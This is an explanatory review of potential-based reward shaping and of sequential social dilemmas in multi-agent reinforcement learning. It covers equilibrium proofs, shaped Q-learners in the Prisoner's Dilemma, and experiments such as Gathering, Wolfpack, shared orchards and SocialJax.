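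Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus preserves the optimal policies for every combination of rewards and transition probabilities, though other changes may still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

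Since any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, the designer can choose one that speeds up learning. Klassen notes that an ideal potential for each state is the highest total reward the agent can expect from it. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero, and every worse action has a negative value. A designer who knew these totals would have little need for a learning agent, but a rough estimate may be enough to speed up learning.

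Ng, Harada and Russell tried such an estimate in a square grid, where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. They assumed that each attempted step towards the goal made about 0.8 steps of progress, and set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. The potential is −22.5 at 18 steps from the goal and −21.25 at 17 steps, so moving one step closer earns a bonus of 1.25. The agent gets this bonus on about 80% of its attempts, for an average of about 1, which cancels the −1 reward for the step.

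They also tried half this potential. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated journey.

Shaping that preserves the best policy does not necessarily speed up learning, however. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. Potential-based shaping was easier to tune, though, because it was much less sensitive to the scale of the bonuses. The theorem may explain why, since multiplying every potential by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas making an ordinary bonus ten times as large may well change it.

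### Potentials as starting estimates

Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves just like an unshaped Q-learner whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. For example, suppose γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent moves from a state with potential 4 to a state with potential 10 and receives a reward of 3. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 to the reward, so if the shaped learner's table starts at zero, its entry rises by 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8. The unshaped learner's entry starts at 4 and rises by 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 10 − 4) = 0.8, so the two entries still differ by 4, the potential of the first state.

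The shaped learner's table starts with all zeros. Its shaping term is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so its total reward is 3 + 5 = 8, and its entry rises from 0 to 0.8. The other learner receives no shaping, but its entry starts at 4 and its value for the next state is 10. Its entry moves a tenth of the way from 4 towards 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, which gives 4.8. Both entries have risen by 0.8, so the difference between them is still 4.

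Wiewiora showed by induction that this holds after any number of updates, as long as both learners have the same experiences. They will tend to, because most agents choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, and adding 4 to all of them doesn't change the choice. The same holds if the agent takes a random action on a small fraction of steps, or if it uses the Boltzmann rule, which gives actions with higher entries a higher probability.

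For a small table, then, the designer can skip the shaping term and initialize the table with the potentials. Shaping may still help when states are continuous or too numerous to list, because the designer can calculate each state's potential as the agent reaches it.

The equivalence also explains why potentials that are too low can slow an agent down badly, even though they leave the best policy unchanged. Earlier work had shown that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too high, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so the agent moves on to others. In a deterministic environment, it then finds the goal in polynomial time.

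Starting values had also determined whether Sandholm and Crites's non-exploring learners cooperated. But for a single agent that keeps trying every action, starting values affect only how long it takes to learn the best policy.

### Leading a Q-learner into cooperation

Babes and colleagues used this sensitivity in 2008 to help Q-learners cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They wanted an agent that could both lead and follow. A follower assumes that its partner's strategy is fixed and looks for the best reply, as a Q-learner does. A leader assumes that its partner will adapt, and makes cooperation worthwhile for that partner, as tit-for-tat does. But against a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat also cooperates and earns 3 per round, while a good follower would defect and earn 4.

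The payoffs were again 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each agent remembered one round, so there were four states. In the table below, the agent's own last move comes first and its partner's second.

| Last round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | D | C | C | C |
| CD | C | D | D | D | D |
| DC | C | D | D | C | D |
| DD | C | D | D | D | C |

Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

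A good strategy for Q-learners has to be a best reply in all four states, because random exploration keeps taking them into states they would otherwise avoid. Game theorists call a pair of such strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat strategies don't form one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and one player has just cooperated while the other defected. If the first player retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the first player's payoffs of 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on have a discounted value of about 21. If it keeps cooperating, it earns 3 in every round, for a discounted value of 30.

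Babes and colleagues checked which of the sixteen deterministic strategies with one round of memory form a subgame perfect equilibrium with a copy of themselves. Only always defect, grim and Pavlov do. Pavlov earns by far the most on average when the players occasionally move at random. Grim players do badly because, after a single random defection, both defect until they happen to cooperate at random in the same round.

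The potentials come from the value of each state to a Pavlov player with a Pavlov partner. Leaving random moves aside, these values are easy to calculate for γ = 0.9:

- After CC or DD, both cooperate from then on, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.
- After CD or DC, both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

A player who defects after CC earns 4 and moves to DC, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, which is less than the 30 it would get by cooperating. The same calculation covers a defection after DD. After CD or DC, a player who cooperates while its partner defects earns nothing and moves to CD, for a total of 25.2 instead of the 28 it would get by defecting. Pavlov is therefore a best reply to itself in all four states.

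With these values as potentials, two players who both follow Pavlov receive a shaped reward of zero in every round. For example, mutual cooperation after CC earns 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0. Exploiting a cooperative partner after CC earns −0.8, and cooperating when Pavlov would defect earns −2.8 if the partner defects. These penalties give the learner an early reason to prefer Pavlov, but only while its partner behaves roughly as Pavlov would. Against a partner who always cooperates, it eventually learns to defect.

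Pavlov's punishment is mild, so the equilibrium requires a small temptation. Defecting gains T − 3 at once but loses 2 in the next round, when both players get 1 instead of 3. Cooperation therefore requires T − 3 ≤ 2γ. With T = 4, this holds for any γ of at least one half. With T = 5, the gain is 2 and the discounted loss is 2γ, so defecting is better for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating.

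Babes and colleagues note that a mutually beneficial equilibrium then requires two rounds of memory. A punishment of two rounds of mutual defection would lower a player's payoff by 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, more than the gain of 2, but the players have to remember which round of the punishment they are in.

### Fewer bad runs, but no better typical run

To test the method, Babes and colleagues had each pair of agents play 40,000 rounds, averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. All the learners chose a random move 10% of the time. For each strategy, the table gives the three percentiles they reported for its payoff per round against an ordinary Q-learner, and its median payoff against a partner that always cooperates.

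| Strategy | Against a Q-learner: low | Median | High | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |

Shaping raised the low figure, the 25th percentile, by about half, from 1.507 to 2.253. The median hardly moved and the high figure fell slightly. Shaping therefore prevented some of the runs in which two learners failed to cooperate, but did little for the typical run. Babes and colleagues describe the shaped learner's reward as around 3 at every percentile, but 2.253 is well below that. Their claim that the shaped learner can follow as well as lead is better supported, since it learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator as fully as plain Q-learning did.

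The result depends on how fast each player learns. The shaped agent had a learning rate of 0.01, while its opponent's was 0.02. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it first and becomes a follower, losing the benefit of shaping. Babes and colleagues consider this unavoidable in an agent that has to lead and follow at the same time. This seriously limits the method, because the designer of one agent may not control the other's learning rate.

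It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from Pavlov. The ordinary Q-learners started with zeros in their tables, although even permanent mutual defection is worth 10 at this discount factor. The shaped learner started with values close to 30. High starting values encourage an agent to keep trying alternatives, whatever strategy the values came from. A control group with 30 in every entry would have separated this effect from that of the difference of 2 between Pavlov's states, but Babes and colleagues did not report one.

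They thought the method might help in games such as Chicken, where a teacher could guide its partner towards one of several unequal equilibria. They mentioned further experiments that suggested it could, but did not give the results. They expected general Markov games to be harder, because the designer would first have to find a good equilibrium and then calculate the potentials from it.

### The proof for several learners

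Ng, Harada and Russell proved their result for a single learning agent. Researchers soon used potentials with several learners without checking that the proof still applied. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) supplied the missing argument in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*.

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to the policies of the others. If the other policies are fixed, shaping lowers the return of any agent i by the same amount, Φᵢ(s₀), whatever the agent does, where Φᵢ is its own potential function. Its best replies are therefore the same with and without shaping. Since this is true of every agent, the game has the same equilibria whether one, several or all agents receive shaping, even if their potentials differ.

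Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and a choice of starting Q-table also holds with multiple agents. Devlin and Kudenko proved this by the same induction, after extending the record of each experience to include every agent's action and reward. An agent cannot distinguish a partner that learned with shaping from one that began with the equivalent table, because both choose actions with the same probabilities.

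A single Q-learner reaches the best policy under the usual conditions, so shaping changes only how long it takes. With several learners, there may be more than one equilibrium, and shaping can change which one they reach, because it changes what one agent explores and therefore what all the agents experience. The proof does not guarantee that they will reach the best equilibrium, or any equilibrium, which depends on the learning algorithm.

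### A coordination game with a safe option

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a game based on one by Craig Boutilier. In each episode, the first agent chooses between a safe path with a reward of 9 and a risky path. On the risky path, both agents choose a or b, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. The equilibria are taking the safe path, matching on a, and matching on b. Mismatched choices are never an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by switching to the safe path.

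Matching is best but hard to learn. Two agents who choose at random on the risky path match half the time and average a reward of 0. The risky path gives a higher average reward than the safe one only when they match more than 95% of the time, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The first agent may therefore stop choosing the risky path before the two learn to coordinate.

Devlin and Kudenko gave one group of agents a helpful potential function that assigned 5 to the start, 10 to the risky path, 15 to the state reached by matching, and 0 elsewhere. A second group had a harmful function, which moved the 15 to the miscoordination state, and a third had no shaping. They ran each group 100 times for 100,000 episodes.

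The unshaped agents reached the best behaviour 72% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with the helpful potential and 0% for agents with the harmful one. The agents with the harmful potential all settled on the safe path, even though their potential favoured miscoordination. They took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the unshaped agents took about 29,000. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with the helpful potential were already more likely to play optimally than the unshaped agents ever were.

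A fourth group received bonuses that were not potential-based: 5 for entering the start, 10 for the risky path and 30 for miscoordination. These agents learned to miscoordinate, which was not an equilibrium of the original game. Adding up the rewards along each path shows why. The calculation for the potentials assumes each episode ends at a potential of zero. The last column leaves out the 5 for entering the start, which every path receives.

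| Path | Environment's reward | With either potential | With the other bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, choices match | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Risky, choices differ | −10 | −15 | 30 |

Either potential lowers every total by 5, so the gaps between the paths do not change. The other bonuses make miscoordination worth 10 more than matching. Without them, matching on the risky path yields 20 more than miscoordinating, so a miscoordination bonus of 15 would have left matching the better choice. An arbitrary bonus can change the equilibria, but it does not always do so. With potentials, the designer does not have to work out the threshold. Even a potential of 30 for miscoordination would leave the totals in the middle column unchanged, because the agents would lose the 30 again when they left that state.

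In this test, Devlin and Kudenko knew which outcome was best and gave it the highest potential. In a larger game, the designer may not know which outcome is best. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, lists as a drawback that potential-based shaping needs task-specific knowledge.

One way to reduce the work is to start from a plan. Devlin describes a method that Marek Grześ and Kudenko developed for single agents. It uses a planning program to produce a rough sequence of steps and gives each state the potential

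Φ(s) = ω × (number of the current step in the plan)

where ω is a scaling factor. The agent gains reward as it advances through the plan, but can still learn to depart from it if the plan is poor. Devlin and Kudenko later extended the idea to several agents in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, where the plans of different agents may conflict. A bad plan can't add a new equilibrium, but like the harmful potential in the coordination game, it may lead the agents to a worse one.

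### No potential removes the one-shot dilemma

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria also shows that it cannot make cooperation an equilibrium where it wasn't one already. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses once and the game ends. If the starting state has a potential of 5 and the end state has a potential of 0, shaping subtracts 5 from every payoff, whatever the players choose. The payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 become −2, −5, −1 and −4. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

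Giving mutual cooperation its own potential does not change the equilibria. Suppose the players enter a state with a potential of 10 when both cooperate. They receive a bonus for entering it and lose that bonus when they move to an end state with a potential of zero. If the game stops before they lose it, the bonus acts as an ordinary reward for mutual cooperation, and the theorem no longer applies.

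The potentials so far depend only on states, so a designer might try to attach the potential to the act of cooperating. In 2003, Wiewiora and two colleagues developed potential-based advice, which lets a single agent use potentials that also depend on actions. In the version Devlin calls look-ahead advice, the learned value of an action becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the agent must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

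Suppose a player's partner always cooperates, and the player receives advice of 2 in favour of cooperating. In the one-shot game, it learns a value of 3 − 2 = 1 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. When choosing, it adds the advice back, compares 3 with 4, and defects. The advice can make it cooperate at first, before it has learned these values, but cannot make cooperation the better choice. Devlin and Kudenko expected the proof about equilibria to extend to this kind of advice.

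Babes and colleagues could use potentials to encourage cooperation because their agents played repeatedly and remembered the last round. Under these conditions, mutual cooperation between Pavlov players was an equilibrium even without shaping, and shaping made the learners more likely to find it. When the temptation payoff T rose to 5, that equilibrium disappeared, and no potential could restore it for agents with one round of memory. To get cooperation in a game with no cooperative equilibrium, a designer has to change the payoffs themselves. The prosocial rewards of 2017 do this by giving each agent a share of its partner's reward.

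### Potentials that change during learning

All these proofs assumed that the designer fixed the potentials before training. By 2012, some researchers were using programs that revised the potentials while the agent learned, and one published view was that the agent could not settle down until its potentials had done so. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They let the potential depend on time as well as on the state:

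F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrives in s′. The agent has to remember the potential that s had on arrival and subtract it when it leaves. Suppose there is no discounting and a state's potential is 5 when the agent enters it but 8 by the time the agent leaves. Subtracting 5 cancels the earlier bonus, while subtracting 8 would leave an unintended penalty of 3, and the sum would no longer telescope.

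With this precaution, shaping changes the return only by −Φ(s₀, t₀), where Φ(s₀, t₀) is the potential of the starting state at the starting time. It therefore leaves the best policy for a single agent and the equilibria for several agents unchanged. Like fixed shaping, this dynamic form cannot make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because it subtracts the same amount from the payoffs of both actions within each game, even if the potential varies between games.

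Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potentials change during learning. A starting table can contain only the potentials that the designer knows at the start, so it can't reproduce the effect of later revisions. An agent with changing potentials may therefore choose differently from one that has the same history but started with the original potentials in its table. For a single agent, the difference is temporary under the usual conditions for convergence, but for several agents it may lead to a different equilibrium.

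Devlin and Kudenko tested the proof with potentials that kept changing. In a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, each step cost 1 and reaching the goal earned 100. One group of agents received a random potential between 0 and 50 for every state they entered. For another group, the maximum random potential increased with the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agents to move away from it. Both groups took longer to learn than agents without shaping, but all of them found the shortest route.

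They then used random potentials in the coordination game, with the payoff for the safe path reduced from 9 to 5. They drew the potentials either between 0 and 50 for every state, or between 35 and 50 for miscoordination and between 0 and 15 for every other state. The unshaped agents reached the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Both shaped groups reached it more often, even the one whose potentials favoured miscoordination, and no group ever settled on miscoordination.

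The improvement can't have come from knowledge of the game, because nothing in the potentials guided the agents towards matching. Devlin and Kudenko attribute it to the change in exploration. Their agents had only 500 episodes to learn, and the chance of a random move started at 30% and fell by 1% of its value after each episode, so it was below 3% by episode 250. Random rewards may have kept the agents trying the risky path long enough to learn to match.

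## 2017: sequential social dilemmas

In the matrix games that researchers had mostly used until then, an agent cooperated by choosing the action C, so it only had to learn that cooperation was worthwhile.

Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that matrix games leave out much of what makes real dilemmas hard. When two crews fish the same bay, for example, holding back takes many small decisions over a season, and a crew can hold back a little or a lot. Neither crew ever sees the whole bay, but each can see some of what the other is doing and adjust partway through. A new crew also has to learn how to fish while it learns whether restraint pays.

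One of cooperation and defection may therefore be much harder to learn than the other, and agents may learn whichever is easier. Changing the payoffs in a matrix game can't reproduce this effect, because agents in such a game can play either move perfectly from the start.

### From behaviour to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. To test whether a game qualifies, a researcher goes through four steps:

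1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks the other player, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation and policies above the upper one as defection. Anything in between belongs to neither set.
2. Draw policies from the two sets and play them against each other in every combination.
3. Average the players' returns for each combination and enter them in a two-by-two table, the empirical payoff matrix.
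4. Check whether the four averages satisfy the social dilemma inequalities for matrix games.

Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted return of a player who follows policy π while its partner follows π′. With πC for a cooperative policy and πD for a defecting one, the entries are

R = V(πC, πC), S = V(πC, πD), T = V(πD, πC), P = V(πD, πD)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state.

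Suppose two agents with peaceful policies collect 30 apples each, and two with aggressive policies collect 20 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 35 and the peaceful one collects 10. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (30 against 20), being exploited (30 against 10) and taking turns at exploitation (60 against 45 for the pair). Greed is 5 (35 − 30) and fear is 10 (20 − 10). Both are positive, so the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

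Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the table above, but not necessarily of the full Markov game, where a player could switch to a policy outside the two sets used to build the table. For example, a player might collect apples peacefully and attack only a partner who has just attacked it.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games to test this. In both, the agents moved around a grid for 1,000 steps per episode, and each saw an image of the area up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. The agents were independent learners. There were far too many possible images for a Q-table, so each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each of eight actions from the image. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent stored its most recent experiences, 100,000 by default, and trained its network on random samples from them.

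In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each. An apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a second hit removes the other player from the game for a fixed time. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. They measured aggression by how often an agent used its beam while both players were in the game. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when tagging removed a rival for a long time, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful or removals were short. The differences appeared early in training, and where aggression changed later, it almost always increased.

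A simple example suggests why players gain more from tagging each other when apples are scarce and removals are long. Suppose a player can collect at most one apple every four steps, and the map grows one every four steps. Two players who share the apples get one every eight steps each. If one player tags the other and removes it for 40 steps, the tagger collects ten apples in that time instead of five. If the removal lasted only four steps, the tagger would gain half an apple, less than the one apple it would lose by spending eight steps aiming. If the map grows an apple every two steps, both players can already collect at their maximum rate, so neither gains anything by removing the other.

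To build the empirical payoff matrix, Leibo and colleagues used policies trained in plentiful, low-conflict settings as cooperators and policies trained in scarce, high-conflict settings as defectors. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because a player who removes its rival has all the apples to itself. There is also fear, because two aggressive players tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

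In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, and the reward per wolf is higher if both are there. The rationale is that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Defection means hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues measured it as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which gives 0 if both are always present and 1 if only one is ever present.

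A higher team reward and a larger capture radius both led to more joint captures. Part of the radius's effect may come from how joint captures are counted, since a larger radius includes partners who are further away. But the wolves did learn to work together, in two ways. Some pairs found each other first, then hunted together. In other pairs, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner before capturing it. Depending on the radius and the reward, Wolfpack produced payoff matrices of all three classic types: Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken.

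### The same matrix, opposite responses

Both games can have a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, so a researcher who looked only at the matrix would expect learners to behave similarly in both. In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners instead of the environment.

| Change in both agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
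| Store of 1,000,000 experiences instead of 100,000 | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

Network size was the only factor that had opposite effects. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017) that in Gathering the larger network was more aggressive at every level of scarcity they tried.

Leibo and colleagues argue that the two games differ in which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other player, but to tag it, the agent has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can catch the prey alone without paying attention to its partner, while a joint capture takes coordination. A larger network helps with the harder behaviour, so it produces more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. This explanation fits the results well, but Leibo and colleagues inferred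 it from them and did not separately measure how hard each skill is to learn. They also point out that the most efficient cooperation in Gathering would need some coordination too, so that both players don't run for the same apple.

In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Sandholm and Crites's agents cooperated with tit-for-tat only when they gave enough weight to future rewards. An attacker in Gathering spends time aiming now and collects extra apples later, so it gains more from attacking if it discounts the future less. An apple 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.005 at 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, however, even agents with a high discount factor did not learn to attack. The larger store of experiences probably reduced aggression because it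 helped agents learn to dodge more than it helped them learn to aim. In Wolfpack, it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

These agents received no shaping term and learned only from the rewards for apples and captures. Any increase in cooperation came from changes the researchers made to the environment or the learning algorithm. The study therefore gave later work environments for testing remedies but did not propose a remedy itself. It also made the designer's job look harder, because a bonus for joint captures can make teamwork worth learning, but wolves that have not yet learned to work together may hardly ever earn it.

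### A shared orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, moved from two players to twelve. Their agents were again independent deep Q-networks without shaping, and they collected apples from a shared orchard. How fast an apple grows back depends on how many others are within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
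|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

In a dense patch, a missing apple grows back after about 10 steps on average. With only one or two neighbouring apples left, it takes about 100 steps, and after an agent picks the last apple in a patch, nothing grows there until the next episode. An agent that leaves the last apple alone gives up the reward for eating it, while all agents share the benefit of regrowth, and another agent may well take the apple anyway. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty.

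Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe how well such a group is doing, so they introduced four measures. Let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i over an episode of T steps with N agents. Each measure is an average over episodes.

- **Efficiency:** U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T. This is the collective return per step.
- **Equality:** E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ). It subtracts the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1.
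- **Sustainability:** S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards.
- **Peace:** P = (N · T − steps that agents spend tagged out) / T. This is the average number of agents in play.

If four agents collect 10 apples each, equality is 1. If one collects all 40, the differences add up to 240, and equality is 1 − 240/320 = 0.25. The measure can't go below 1/N, and it doesn't depend on the total collected, so four agents with one apple each also score 1. Sustainability also needs careful interpretation, because collecting apples later raises the score. A group that picks apples steadily over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the map within 200 steps scores below 200, but a group that collected nothing for the first 900 steps would score above 900.

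A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples without running out. Twelve agents on a large map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, they learned to find apples, stopped using the beam, and left enough apples for more to grow back. In the second, between about episodes 900 and 1,500, they became so good at collecting that they stripped the map halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

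After that the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its early level. The agents had learned to tag one another, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With several agents out of the game at any time, the rest could harvest without exhausting the orchard, even though they had not learned restraint. Efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. A researcher who looked only at the collective return would have seen that the group solved its dilemma, but not that it did so by tagging.

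The beam also let agents claim territory. In one test, only one of the twelve agents could use it. That agent kept the others out of a small part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven usually exhausted the rest. It collected more apples than any of them. When all twelve could use the beam, inequality was higher on maps where walls gave regions a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of its apples. The others eventually caught up on one such map but never did on another, where one region was more fertile.

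### Many players in one diagram

A payoff table for twelve players with two options each has 2¹², or 4,096, cells. Perolat and colleagues used a simpler diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling had introduced in 1973. If only the number of cooperators matters, and not who they are, two curves are enough. They show a player's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting, depending on how many of the other players cooperate.

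Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, based the definition for N players on this diagram. With x for the number of other players who cooperate, C(x) for the payoff from cooperating and D(x) for the payoff from defecting, a game with two separate sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma if:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
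2. C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating with everyone is better than being the only cooperator.
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues indexed these conditions by the total number of cooperators, so their second condition refers to the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. The version here, with notation from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), avoids this problem by counting only the cooperators among the other players.

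Suppose five crews share a bay, and each either holds back or overfishes.

| Other crews that hold back (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for holding back, C(x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff for overfishing, D(x) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain from overfishing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Each crew gets 10 if all five hold back and 4 if all overfish, while a lone cooperator gets 2. Overfishing gives a crew a higher payoff for every x, so the crews face both fear and greed. The only equilibrium is therefore for all five to overfish, which gives them a total payoff of 20 instead of 50.

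*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds the minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. Here it is three, because two cooperators get C(1) = 4 each, no more than if everyone overfished, while three get C(2) = 6 each. A larger minimum generally makes coordination harder.

The table also shows how large a fixed bonus for cooperating has to be. A bonus over 6 makes holding back the best choice for everyone. With a bonus of 4.5, holding back is better if at most two others do so, and overfishing is better if three or more do. The crews then settle with three holding back and two overfishing, and their payoffs total 44, not counting the bonus. While a bonus too small to offset the fear in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma left a Stag Hunt, a bonus too small to offset the greed here leaves a game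 like Chicken, in which some crews overfish and the others hold back.

Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram comparing agents that tagged others with a beam and agents that did not. Late in training, tagging gave an agent a higher return than refraining, however many others refrained, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. The average return was highest when seven agents refrained and five tagged.

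The definition for N players allows that result because it has no counterpart to the two-player condition that steady cooperation must yield more reward than taking turns at exploitation. A group may therefore do best when some members defect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) adds the requirement that the group's total reward rise whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. Under that rule, refraining from the beam would not count as cooperation in the orchard, because the average reward falls after the seventh agent refrains. Schelling diagrams also assume that all players are interchangeable, so they cannot represent a group in which only one agent can tag.

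### Checking the dilemma in practice

A researcher who builds a new environment still has to find policies for the two curves. Hughes and colleagues changed the environment to force the behaviour they wanted. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river, so they made some agents defectors by taking away their ability to clean.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine environments, most of them from an earlier benchmark called Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of the simplest one take under three hours, compared with an estimated 150 hours or more for publicly available Melting Pot code. The researchers used a common reward, which gives every agent the group's total, to train cooperators, and individual rewards to train defectors. They then mixed the two types of agent in different proportions and averaged the results over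 30 episodes.

They found fear in six of the nine environments, meaning that cooperating was the better choice if everyone else cooperated, but not if some of the others defected. In an open orchard like Perolat's, for example, a single defector ruined the harvest by taking the last apples in each patch. Ruining the harvest in an orchard split into two rooms took more than one defector. The other three environments mainly showed greed. In Clean Up, SocialJax's version of the river game, apples grew only with at least three cooperators, and once three agents were cleaning, another did better by leaving the work to them.

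These diagrams are weaker evidence about greed than about fear. The defectors had trained with other selfish agents, so they had little practice exploiting cooperators. A defector trained alongside cooperators might learn to profit from them in ways the diagrams don't show. The results also don't always match the classical games that Guo and colleagues assign to their environments. For example, they list a mining game under Stag Hunt, where fear is the only reason to defect, but its diagram mainly shows greed.

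*OpenSocialJax* skips the training. Its diagrams use a language model, GPT-6-Luna, to control five players. The prompt tells each player either to care about the whole group more than its own score or to care only about its own score. The prompts are otherwise identical, and no player is told the others' roles. Both environments passed the test. Skipping the training saves time, but the curves depend on how well the model follows its assigned roles, and a model that defects poorly could make a dilemma look milder than it is.

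Guo and colleagues also measured how well agents do under different rewards. All agents in the table below used IPPO, a common algorithm in which each agent learns independently. In the half-shared column, another agent's reward counts half as much as an agent's own.

| Environment | How agents cooperate | Main reason to defect | Individual reward | Half-shared | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
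| Coins | leave the other player's coins | fear | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | leave apples to regrow | fear | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | the same, in two rooms | fear | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | the same, with two doors per room | fear | 69 | 292 | 342 |
| Mushrooms | eat the kind that feeds the others | fear | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | give away tokens, which then triple | fear | 105 | 299 | 505 |
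| Clean Up | clean the river | greed | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | mine gold together | greed | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | collect cooperative tokens | greed | 144 | 260 | 227 |

Individual reward did worst in every environment, even the six where full cooperation appeared stable once agents reached it. In Clean Up, selfish agents ended up with no apples.

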